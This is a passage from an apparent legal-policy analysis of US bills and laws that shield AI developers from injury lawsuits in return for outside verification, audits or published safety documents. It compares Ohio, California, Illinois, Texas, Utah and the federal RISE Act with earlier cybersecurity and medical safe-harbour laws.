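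If all of that holds, the court presumes that the defendant is not liable. This is wider than a presumption of reasonable care, because it seems to reach strict product liability too. To overturn it the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil case. With that evidence she must show that the defendant did at least one of the following:

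- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions;
- failed to keep to what it had told the verifier;
- failed to meet a condition on which the verification expressly depended;
- failed to tell the verifier about newly found risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards, material changes in the system's risks or other information the verifier requires;
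- failed to carry out a corrective action that the verifier had prescribed.

She must also show, to the same high standard, that this conduct was a proximate cause of her injury, meaning one direct enough to count legally.

Ordinary carelessness, the basis of most injury claims, is not on the list, but the last four items don't mention intent, so a careless developer can still fall under them. For example, a developer that promised its verifier to monitor conversations for signs of self-harm, then let the monitoring lapse through an oversight, has failed to keep to what it said. If it never made that promise and the verifier never asked for one, the same oversight does not make it liable. In effect, the verifier's requirements replace the jury's idea of reasonable care, and an injured person's rights depend on what the verifier required.

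A related weakness is that developers must report only the risks they have identified and the shortcomings they know about, so a developer that does less to look for problems has fewer to report. The bill partly addresses this by making every verifier require ongoing monitoring, but it lets the verifier propose how much.

A bigger gap concerns companies that use someone else's AI system. The presumption is not limited to developers, so it would also protect a pharmacy chain that puts a verified health assistant on its website. If the pharmacy never dealt with the verifier, it made no statements or promises to it, and hardly any item on the list except recklessness could apply. If customers then complained about strange advice and the pharmacy carelessly left the assistant running, it could end up better protected than the developer that went through verification.

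The protection would also give companies little legal certainty, because it might end suddenly. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the type the verifier was supposed to prevent, but could first give the verifier a chance to fix the problem. The presumption requires the verifier to be licensed at the time of injury, so it would apparently not apply to people hurt after the revocation, whether by that system or by any other the verifier had approved. One developer's accident could therefore end its competitors' protection.

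### California's certification shield

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March Senator Jerry McNerney replaced its text with a proposal for multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), private bodies that the attorney general would designate to certify AI models and applications. MROs were an earlier form of the IVOs in later drafts.

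The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) contains the original protection. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI system, "it shall be an affirmative defense to liability" that the system "was certified by an MRO" at the time of the plaintiff's injuries. The only exception is for claims of intentional misconduct. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called this "certain legal protections", while the law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield".

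This defence went further than the one in Ohio's bill. It had no exception for recklessness, and it would have applied even if the certificate did not cover the risk that caused the harm. Certifiers had to have a plan for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control, but a developer certified for those risks could have used the defence against someone injured in a car.

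The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the hearing on 29 April, called the bill's court protection for certified AI "near total immunity". In one of its examples, a company buys a certified application for its self-driving fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover from either the company or the developer. If a certified companion chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide, the family would lose the right to sue that another California bill would create.

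The committee's staff also thought the shield would create bad incentives. A company using a certified system would do best not to examine its dangers, because the company could lose the defence only if someone showed that it had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for clients would have reason to lower their standards.

Consumer advocates opposed the bill because of its liability shield. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts can already treat a good certifier's standards as the measure of reasonable care, so a company that meets them has a defence without a new law. They wrote that injured people should not lose their rights if the standards prove inadequate. A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally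 shoots down a passenger plane. Under the bill, the coalition argued, the developer would escape liability even if the attorney general had already begun to remove the certifier's designation. The coalition preferred to require AI companies to submit to regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must.

Industry groups opposed it too, although their members stood to gain from the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers and complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective meaning. TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and worried that the certifiers would exclude people from industry.

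The committee listed only Fathom and 21 individuals as supporters. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too fast for a traditional agency, and that expert bodies answerable to the government could write rules that keep up. Outside the hearing, Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary approach but urged caution about who would certify companies' good faith. Fathom had its own interest in the bill, and told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers, though it takes no donations from corporations.

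No AI developer is listed as a supporter, which casts some doubt on the theory behind the bill, that developers would accept outside scrutiny to get this protection. They may have disliked the certifiers more than they feared lawsuits, or hoped for better terms from Congress.

### How the shield became an evidence rule

McNerney accepted the committee's main objection, and on 1 May 2025 a weaker rule replaced the defence. According to the versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification now created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, and companies using the developer's system no longer benefited. The presumption gave the developer very little protection, because a plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found "contrary to the presumption".

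The bill then stalled when the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 23 May. Committee staff expected that the presumption could make trials more complex, and an eight-hour day in court costs about $10,500.

When the bill returned in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission that would designate IVOs and lists no provision about lawsuits. TechNet still opposed the bill, now complaining that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill on 27 January by 31 votes to 7.

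In July, the Assembly's privacy committee restored a provision on lawsuits to the bill, in a much milder form. Under its amendment, an audit would be relevant but not conclusive in a case over harm from an AI system. By then, with the liability shield gone, the committee's list of opponents no longer included the consumer attorneys, the children's advocates or TechEquity. Several groups concerned about AI's effects on the public, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and Oakland Privacy, had registered support. TechNet and the Valley Industry and Commerce Association remained opposed, and the Chamber of Commerce would have accepted the bill only with changes.

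Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the plan for state safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes but still expressed concern about third-party audits. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records the Assembly's vote of 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed to the final text the same day with no votes against. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

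Section 8898.4(b) of *SB 813*, as signed (GovBuddy, 2026), applies to lawsuits alleging that a defendant's AI system, or its use of one, caused harm. A completed audit of the system to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The same section provides that nobody is liable solely for failing to comply with such a standard, and that no company has to undergo an audit.

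| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in court | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence against everything except intentional misconduct | Any defendant |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome | Developers |
| January 2026 | None | Nobody |
| Signed September 2026 | The court may weigh the audit, which does not decide the case | Either side may use it |

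The signed version adds little for developers, because courts already generally admitted evidence of compliance. The statute should help a developer whose opponent argues that a private audit is irrelevant, although a judge can still exclude relevant evidence for other reasons, such as its tendency to mislead a jury. It also helps plaintiffs, because an audit that found problems is just as relevant as a clean one.

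The wording is open to dispute. The statute counts "the fact" that an audit took place, but doesn't mention its result. It defines a covered audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law, which may not involve testing the model. It also became less clear which standards the state would "identify" after the legislature dropped the plan for the state to write safety standards. The legislature presumably meant the existing standards that the Government Operations Agency must consider when it sets criteria for verifiers.

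Nobody will know soon how the law works in court. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January. But the agency has until the beginning of 2028 to publish its requirements, and an injured person's case would take years more to reach a jury.

### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

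Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot in May 2026 as section 47 of HB 5222, a consumer protection bill that also covers baby food and event tickets. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that section 47 replaced substantially similar provisions in section 33 of SB 5, an AI bill. According to Fathom, both bills passed both chambers, SB 5 by 32 votes to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House.

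The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers for the pilot, and companies choose whether to have their products verified. Fathom describes the reward as a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in private civil litigation. That phrase suggests a rule like California's, in which the jury hears about the verification and decides how much weight to give it. A lawyer could also use the phrase for a presumption, but it doesn't suggest immunity.

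Unlike the other states, Connecticut requires an evaluation of its pilot. The University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy must carry it out and recommend whether to make the pilot permanent and whether to recognise other states' verifications. The institute should be able to learn how many companies sign up and what the verifiers make them change, but it is much less likely to learn whether verified systems injure fewer people. Serious injuries are rare, and five verifiers may not cover enough systems for a difference to show.

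Virginia has only ordered a study of IVOs. In April 2026, according to Fathom, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed SB 384 and HB 797, which direct the state's Technology and Science Commission to conduct it. Neither law changes the rules for injury lawsuits in Virginia.

### One claim in four states

A hypothetical case shows how much these rules matter to the person suing. A developer sells a health assistant that an approved verifier has tested for dangerous medication advice and passed. The developer then rushes out an update without running its usual test on dosing questions. The updated assistant misreads a unit and tells a woman with diabetes to inject ten times her normal dose of insulin. She survives with a lasting brain injury and $4 million in losses, and she sues the developer for negligence.

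Her lawyer will take a third of whatever she wins and must first spend $300,000 on expert witnesses and other costs. The chances in the table are guesses, meant only to show the direction and rough size of each effect.

| Stage | No special rule | California | Connecticut | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer relies on | Any evidence of care, including the certificate | An audit to a standard the state has identified | Verification by an approved body | Verification at the time of injury, for this risk and market |
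| Where the court starts | She must prove her case | She must prove her case | She must prove her case | The court presumes that the developer is not liable |
| What she looks for in the records | Carelessness | Carelessness, and gaps in the audit | Carelessness, and gaps in the verification | One of the six listed kinds of conduct |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | More likely than not | Clear and convincing |
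| Her chance of winning | 60% | 55% | 50% | 35% or 5% |
| Average value of her claim | $2.4 million | $2.2 million | $2 million | $1.4 million or $0.2 million |
| Lawyer's average share | $800,000 | $733,000 | $667,000 | $467,000 or $67,000 |

In a state with no rule, the plaintiff's whole case is that the developer skipped a test a reasonable company would have run. The jury can see that the developer normally ran it. When the developer presents its certificate, her lawyer answers that the verifier examined the system before the update.

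California's rule hardly changes the argument. If the plaintiff objects that the audit is irrelevant, the developer can point to the statute, which may persuade a few jurors. But an audit of internal controls may well list the dosing test as one of them, and the developer would then have to explain why it ignored its own control. In Connecticut the verifier will have assessed the product itself, so its approval is likely to carry somewhat more weight. If Connecticut's rule turned out to be a presumption, the plaintiff's chances would fall further, but not nearly as far as in Ohio unless the standard of proof also rose.

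In Ohio, the result depends on what the developer told its verifier, which the plaintiff cannot know when she first visits a lawyer. Suppose the developer had said it would repeat the dosing test after every update. It skipped the test out of haste, but that still broke its promise. The plaintiff must also show by clear and convincing evidence that the test would have caught the error. The developer argues that its test questions used a different unit and would have missed it. Her expert disagrees and is probably right, but this standard of proof requires more than that, so her chance of winning is 35% rather than 60%.

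If the developer had made no such promise and the verifier had set no such condition, nothing on the list would apply, even though the company was careless and she was seriously injured. She could try to prove that skipping the test was reckless, but one missed test under time pressure is weak evidence of recklessness, and the judge could end the lawsuit before trial.

She would probably never get that far. A lawyer who expects to earn $67,000 on average will not spend $300,000 on a case. Even the better version of the Ohio case is risky, since a lawyer can't tell which version it is without the verifier's file and usually gets such files only after suing. Much of the effect of Ohio's presumption would therefore not appear in court records, because the cases would never be filed.

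The bill could have made it easier for people with a serious claim to find out what a developer promised by giving them access to the verifier's files. Verifiers must keep the documents behind their annual reports for ten years, so the evidence would at least survive for that long. The advisory council would publish the reports in redacted form, but they give aggregated results, which would not show a claimant what one developer promised.

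### Does the public gain enough to make up for it?

Supporters of verification have a good answer to the objection that victims lose compensation. Preventing an injury is better than compensating someone for it, and if verification makes developers test more carefully, fewer people will be injured. The example shows how many injuries verification would have to prevent to make up for the lost compensation.

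Suppose 100 people a year suffer injuries like hers, with losses totaling $400 million. With a 60% chance of winning, they recover $240 million on average and bear the other $160 million themselves. Under the harsher version of Ohio's rule, each victim bears $3.8 million on average, so injuries must fall to 42 a year to keep the victims' combined share at $160 million. If the developers had promised to repeat the test, each victim would bear $2.6 million, and injuries would have to fall to 61. In California, they would have to fall to 88.

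These thresholds are too strict in one way, because no payment fully makes up for a brain injury and most people would give up some compensation for a lower chance of one. They are too lenient in another, because only the injuries that the legal reward prevents should count, and some of these developers would have let testers in without it. Still, a fall from 100 injuries to 42 is a lot to expect from a certificate, while a fall to 88 seems possible if the verifiers are competent.

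Supporters can also argue that if a verifier demands everything a reasonable company would do, a developer that meets its demands has not been careless, and the victim would have lost a negligence case in any state. The presumption then removes only claims that would have failed and spares everyone the cost of a trial. The natural response is the consumer attorneys' argument in California that an ordinary court will recognise standards that good, so a presumption makes a difference mainly when the standards are worse. That objection is hard to answer for harms a verifier overlooked. The presumption does offer certainty beforehand, but the burden falls on people hurt when the standards fall short.

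The evidence Fathom has offered also does not settle whether verified systems are safer. In the Senate's January analysis, Fathom cites financial reporting standards, cybersecurity frameworks and LEED, a green-building certificate, as models that worked. These examples show that private expert bodies can write standards that industries adopt, but they provide little evidence on whether such standards reduce injuries. LEED also became popular without protecting builders from claims by people hurt in their buildings.

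Ohio's legislators could keep most of their bill's advantages while disadvantaging victims less. They could limit the presumption to developers that went through verification, as California did in May 2025, and let plaintiffs overturn it on the ordinary standard of proof. If the developer had broken its word to the verifier, the woman in the example would then have roughly the same chance of winning as in a state without a rule. The developer would still be protected for harms that the verifier had examined and that the developer had honestly tried to prevent. It is doubtful that developers would want such a modest reward, since none of them registered support for the much larger one in California.

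## Protection earned by following a standard or publishing a safety plan

No AI developer registered support for California's certification-based liability shield, but OpenAI supported one in Illinois that did not involve outside verifiers. Several American laws and bills now protect companies that follow a recognised standard, publish a document or keep a written policy. The company usually decides whether it qualifies, and nobody checks until someone sues. Older laws on data breaches and medical malpractice offered similar protection, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

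### Illinois's shield for catastrophes

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed on 4 February 2026, dealt only with very large disasters. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines a "critical harm" as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or destroys at least $1 billion of property. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways: someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acts "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

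A developer would not be liable for such a harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety and security protocol on its website and follow it until it released the model. At release, it would also have to publish a transparency report there, summarizing the test results and what it did about the risks it found.

Neither document required an outside test. The protocol had to state "whether and how" the developer would use third parties to assess the risks, so a developer could comply by writing that it would not use any. The developer could also redact both documents to protect trade secrets, proprietary information or the model's security. The bill did not direct any agency to read them.

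The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a released model for critical harm, but the shield depended only on what the developer did "prior to the release". Under a literal reading, a company that promised to monitor for misuse but stopped a month after launch would keep its protection unless a court found the lapse reckless.

A developer needed neither document for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk from a model it had already evaluated. This exemption is sensible for a minor update, but the developer did the earlier evaluation itself, and a developer that tests a new model lightly is less likely to foresee a difference.

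A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. The federal option is the closest the bill came to outside testing, but the agency did not have to test the model that caused the harm, and the model did not have to pass any test. The bill was also loosely drafted. A developer that took either option would be "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection, which also contains the exception for recklessness, so a reckless developer could have claimed protection. A court would probably have rejected that claim, but the victims' lawyers would have had to win the argument.

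Because of these alternatives, the largest developers could have gained the shield for work they were already doing. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed federal testing agreements, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that the government's testing centre had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, though the notice later disappeared from its website. The bill also accepted compliance with another state's similar safety framework in place of its own terms, and California and New York had already passed such laws.

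### Who would have gained and how much

The threshold gives a developer sued over a disaster a strange incentive to prove that the disaster was large enough to qualify for protection and that its own model did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Suppose a careless developer's model, acting on its own, seriously injures 99 people, who each lose $2 million. The developer owes $198 million, but it would owe nothing if the model had injured one more person.

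Many disasters would still have fallen outside the liability shield. If a hacker directed a model through every step of an attack on a hospital network, the model would not have acted without human intervention, and the attack would not involve any of the listed kinds of weapons. Ordinary negligence law would apply, regardless of how many patients died.

Even for the harms it covered, the shield was worth less than it appears. If the developer is judgment-proof beyond $20 billion, as in the earlier example, the protection matters mainly for harms between $1 billion and $20 billion. If the yearly chance of owing $5 billion for such a harm is one in 1,000, a complete shield saves the developer $5 million a year on average. But an Illinois statute would govern only some of the claims from a national disaster. If it governed a twentieth of them, the saving would be $250,000 a year. That would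 easily cover the cost of publishing two documents that the company has mostly written already, but not the $6 million testing programme in the earlier example.

OpenAI was probably interested in the precedent. The company said it hoped state laws would "inform a national framework" (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026). It had already pursued part of the idea in August 2025, when its chief global affairs officer wrote to California's governor about letting federal and international safety frameworks count towards compliance with state law (Lehane, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025).

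### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for SB 3444, arguing for federal rules over a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

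Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities, while under SB 3444 a victim would have to show intent or recklessness. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible".

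PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that even the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, wrote in an April email that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. It also quotes Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, who said that 90% of the Illinois residents his group polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but the exemption would have been hard for politicians to defend.

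In May OpenAI changed its position. In written testimony obtained by Transformer, Niedermeyer told the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the shield as an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because the shield was the bill's central provision, the documents were the conditions for getting it, and Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

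OpenAI and Anthropic then both supported SB 315 (Moore, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, and it requires annual outside audits of the largest developers (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). SB 3444 did not advance. Its official history lists four committee deadlines and no committee vote, and the senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

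### Texas: protection for what a company finds itself

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes a protection that gives companies a reason to look for problems. It covers anyone who develops an AI system offered or provided in the state, under the definition in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). It prohibits a short list of uses, such as building a system intended to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties range from about $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not.

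Mondaq's *Texas legislature passes comprehensive AI bill* summarises the defence. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers in any of these ways:

- feedback from others;
- its own testing, including red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults;
- following guidelines from a state agency;
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework.

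The statute names the generative AI profile of the federal AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but other national or international frameworks also count. The framework requirement applies only to violations found through internal review, so a company that finds a violation by testing doesn't need to follow any framework.

This reduces K, the cost of having damaging test records, because an engineer who reports a violation after a red-team exercise gives the company a defence. However, the tester can be an employee, and the state never needs to see the test.

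The defence is limited. TRAIGA gives injured people no right to sue but leaves their ordinary tort claims intact, so a record that protects a company from the attorney general may still count against it in a negligence case. The prohibitions also depend mostly on intent, which testing seldom reveals. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the violation, and the company must then report and document the fix and change its policies to prevent further violations. This provision probably matters more in practice than the defence, because a company that can end a case this way has little need of a defence at trial.

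### The RISE Act: publishing for professionals

In June 2025 US Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. The bill would give AI developers immunity from civil claims over errors that arise when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and evaluated the model and where the model performs badly, and a model specification, which sets out the instructions that govern the model's behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and update its documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered failure. A developer would lose the immunity for recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct.

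Suppose a radiologist uses a model that misses tumours in patients with a rare lung condition, and one of those patients dies as a result. If the developer knew of the weakness and disclosed it, the radiologist should have taken extra care, and it seems fair to hold the radiologist responsible for the death. American drug law already follows this logic, since a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor.

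If the developer never tested the model on such patients, nobody would have found the problem, so the model card would not mention it. The developer would still be immune as long as the omission was merely careless. The radiologist could not have known about the problem either, so the patient's family might well lose against both. A drug manufacturer has had to submit its evidence to a regulator, but under the RISE Act no outsider would check the model card against the model.

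The professionals might check the systems themselves, because they would bear the liability that the developer had shed and their malpractice insurers would want to know which systems were reliable. A large hospital group could make testing a condition of buying, but a solo lawyer could not and would have to trust the published documents.

### Utah: a filed policy or an agreement with the state

Utah's HB 452, passed in 2025, regulates chatbots that offer mental health support. It gives a supplier an affirmative defence if it writes a detailed policy, files it with the state's consumer protection division, keeps the required documentation and follows the policy. The policy must show that licensed therapists helped develop the chatbot, and that the supplier tests it before release and regularly afterwards. The supplier must also show how it will respond when a user is in immediate danger.

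Utah's defence requires more than SB 3444 did in Illinois. Its duties cover one kind of product with known dangers and continue after release. Suppliers can still choose the examiner, since the regular safety reviews may be internal or external audits. The defence sits in the part of Utah's code that governs mental health professionals and seems to apply to charges of unlawful or unprofessional practice, so a family suing over a suicide under ordinary tort law might not face it.

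Utah also makes individual agreements with companies. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created a state office that can offer a company lower fines and time to correct violations while it tries out a new product. The company must still compensate users where the agreement requires it. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews routine prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software acts alone, and the company reports its results to the state.

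Utah's agreements give an outsider a better view of a system at work than the other protections in this group do. State officials see the application, negotiate the safeguards and can end the agreement. They have to do this separately for each company, which suits a prescription service better than a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users. Officials who want to attract AI companies may also be reluctant to find fault with the ones they chose.

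### Cybersecurity: the standard as a defence

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the model for several of these laws. When customers sue a company after a data breach, the act gives it an affirmative defence to tort claims that it failed to protect their information, provided it had and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework, the international ISO 27000 standards and, for hospitals, the federal health privacy rules. What counts as reasonable depends on the company's size and resources, and on how sensitive its data are.

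Ohio does not require a certificate or an audit. Outsiders examine a company's security only if it chooses a framework that requires them to, such as the federal programme for cloud services, which uses accredited assessors. A company that chooses NIST's framework can assess itself. After a breach, it then has to prove that it followed the framework, and the plaintiffs' experts will search its records for the control that failed.

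Other states copied the idea and varied the reward:

| State and year | What a qualifying company gains | What the company must have |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Affirmative defence to tort claims over a breach | Written programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework |
| Utah, 2021 | Affirmative defence, which a company loses if it knew of the threat and did not act in reasonable time | Written programme |
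| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | Written programme that conforms to a recognised framework |
| Iowa, 2023 | Affirmative defence to tort claims | Written programme that conforms to a recognised framework |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No liability in class actions, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | Nothing |
| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages, for firms with fewer than 250 employees | Programme scaled to the firm's size |

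Tennessee dropped the condition altogether, a warning that companies can end up with the protection without having to earn it. Texas kept the condition but scaled the duties to company size. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs little more than password rules and staff training, while one with 100 or more must follow a full framework. Utah's act also provides that a risk assessment does not by itself count as notice of a threat, so a company can commission one without losing its defence over everything in the report.

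No one knows how many companies have changed their security because of these laws. Companies invoke Ohio's defence only when sued and do not register for it beforehand. Most suits over breaches settle or fail on other grounds, such as customers not having suffered any real loss. There seems to be no published estimate of whether breaches became rarer in Ohio after 2018. Such an estimate would be hard to make because Ohio companies hold data on people elsewhere and must follow other states' laws too.

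### What encryption exemptions did

A narrower protection in cybersecurity has a better record. Most states require a company to tell people when it loses their data, and many exempt encrypted data. Notifying thousands of customers is expensive and embarrassing, so the exemption rewards companies for following one technical standard.

*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, 2011) compares American hospitals' use of encryption software with publicised losses of patient data in the second half of the 2000s. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification rules, and hospitals in those states were more likely to encrypt. The differences between state laws let Miller and Tucker separate hospitals that encrypted because of the exemption from those that would have done so anyway. They found no fall in publicised data losses among hospitals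 that used encryption, and losses through insider fraud and missing equipment rose.

Those are the kinds of loss that encryption does little to prevent or that careful handling would have prevented. Staff with passwords can read encrypted records, and a hospital that trusts its software may be less careful with laptops. In the terms of the earlier model, the reward led the hospitals to adopt encryption, but e was close to zero, and moral hazard may account for the rest of the result. The result is more striking because those states did not require hospitals to report losses of encrypted data, which alone should have reduced the number of publicised losses.

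The study counted only publicised losses, and hospitals that encrypt may be better at noticing a missing computer. It also counted incidents, not the harm to patients, and a stolen laptop does less damage if nobody can read its contents. Hospital security in the 2000s is also very different from the safety of an AI model. Still, the finding does suggest that a legislature should be wary of rewarding a single measure simply because it is easy to verify.

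Disclosure laws did somewhat better. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) estimates that state notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. States passed these laws in different years, so the study compares identity theft before and after each law with the trend elsewhere. It uses complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, which are rough data because many victims never complain.

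This is weaker support for SB 3444 and the RISE Act than it might appear, although both also relied on publication. The breach laws require a company to admit a specific failure to the people it affected. A safety protocol describes what a company intends to do, and the company can publish a reassuring one without having done anything difficult. A law requiring prompt reports of AI incidents would resemble the breach laws more closely.

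### Medicine: guidelines as a defence

Doctors have had a form of legal protection for following a standard for longer than software companies have. In an ordinary malpractice case, expert witnesses tell the jury what a competent doctor would have done. A clinical guideline, which recommends how to treat a particular condition, could settle that question in advance, and doctors who felt safe from lawsuits might stop ordering unnecessary tests.

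Maine tried this with doctors in the 1990s, adopting about 20 guidelines in fields such as anaesthesia, emergency medicine and obstetrics. One guideline covered when emergency doctors could safely skip an X-ray of an injured patient's neck. A doctor who joined the project could use compliance with a guideline as an affirmative defence, and patients could not use a guideline as evidence against a participating doctor. Most eligible doctors joined, probably because joining had few drawbacks and could only help them in court.

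Accounts of the project generally report only one case in which a doctor raised the defence, and Maine found no measurable effect on malpractice claims, settlement costs or insurance premiums. A defence might also work outside court, if lawyers turned down cases that it would defeat, but the lack of an effect on claims gave no sign of this. However, Maine is a small state and about 20 guidelines cover a tiny part of medicine, so a modest effect would have been difficult to see.

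*Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (1995), by Andrew Hyams and colleagues, examined how guidelines worked without a special defence, using 259 claims from the files of two insurers. Guidelines played a significant part in fewer than one in ten claims, and plaintiffs used them to show carelessness more often than doctors used them to disprove it. Audits may follow the same pattern in California, where either side can use them. The claims came from only two insurers and predate the spread of modern guidelines, so the direction of the findings is more reliable than the exact figures.

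Oregon considered a stronger defence about 20 years after Maine. *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid by Physicians* (2014), by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, tests the likely effect on fewer than 300 closed malpractice claims in the state. Reviewers assessed whether a guideline had applied to the patient's care, whether the doctor had followed it, and whether a safe harbour would have changed the result of the claim. It would have done so in the doctor's favour in about 1% of the claims.

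Many claims concern mistakes that no guideline addresses, such as a slip during surgery or a lost test result. Where a guideline did apply, doctors had often departed from it, which is partly why they were sued. Kachalia and colleagues therefore thought the main benefit would come from doctors following guidelines more often and injuring fewer patients.

That would be a good outcome, but it requires doctors to change their habits for a reward they would almost never receive. They might do so if they overestimated the protection or needed only a small incentive. The simulation can't show whether they would, because it applied a hypothetical law to old cases, and nobody involved in those cases knew such a law might exist. It also couldn't count the suits that patients' lawyers would have declined to bring.

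### What a rarely used defence is worth

A company will not pay much for a defence that it knows changes the result in only 1% of cases. In the earlier example, a safe harbour that removed 30% of the developer's $9 million expected loss was worth $2.7 million a year. One that removes the whole loss in 1% of claims is worth $90,000 a year, which would not cover the salary of one good evaluator. Malpractice claims are much more varied than claims against a single AI developer, so 1% is not a forecast, but the figure would have to be far higher for a defence of this kind to change the developer's decision.

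The more specific a standard is, the less often a defence based on it applies. Maine's guideline on neck X-rays specified exactly what a doctor should do, so compliance was strong evidence that the doctor had been careful, but the guideline was relevant to very few patients. NIST's AI framework recommends that an organisation map, measure and manage its risks. That applies to almost every AI system, so compliance is little help in deciding whether a company should have caught the particular fault that hurt someone. AI has few standards as specific as Maine's. Utah's rules for mental health chatbots come closest, because they cover one use and name the situations the supplier must prepare for, such as a user being suicidal.

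A rarely used defence at least does little harm to victims. Maine's patients lost almost nothing, and Ohio's breach victims can still argue that a company's programme did not meet the framework. By contrast, SB 3444 and the RISE Act would have protected developers in nearly every case within their scope, because almost any large developer can publish the required documents. Many developers would use a shield with such easy conditions, but wide use would not be evidence of safety.

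A legislature could make a narrow defence more attractive without widening it. It could decide in advance whether a company qualifies, so that the company doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit to argue about its records. Utah's filing requirement does part of this, though filing a policy does not mean the state has approved it. The legislature could also make the defence conditional on an outside test of a specific danger and give the company strong protection for that danger only, which is roughly what Ohio's HB 628 attempts with its licensed verifiers. The test would make the protection more expensive to obtain, but it would give a jury better reason to respect it.

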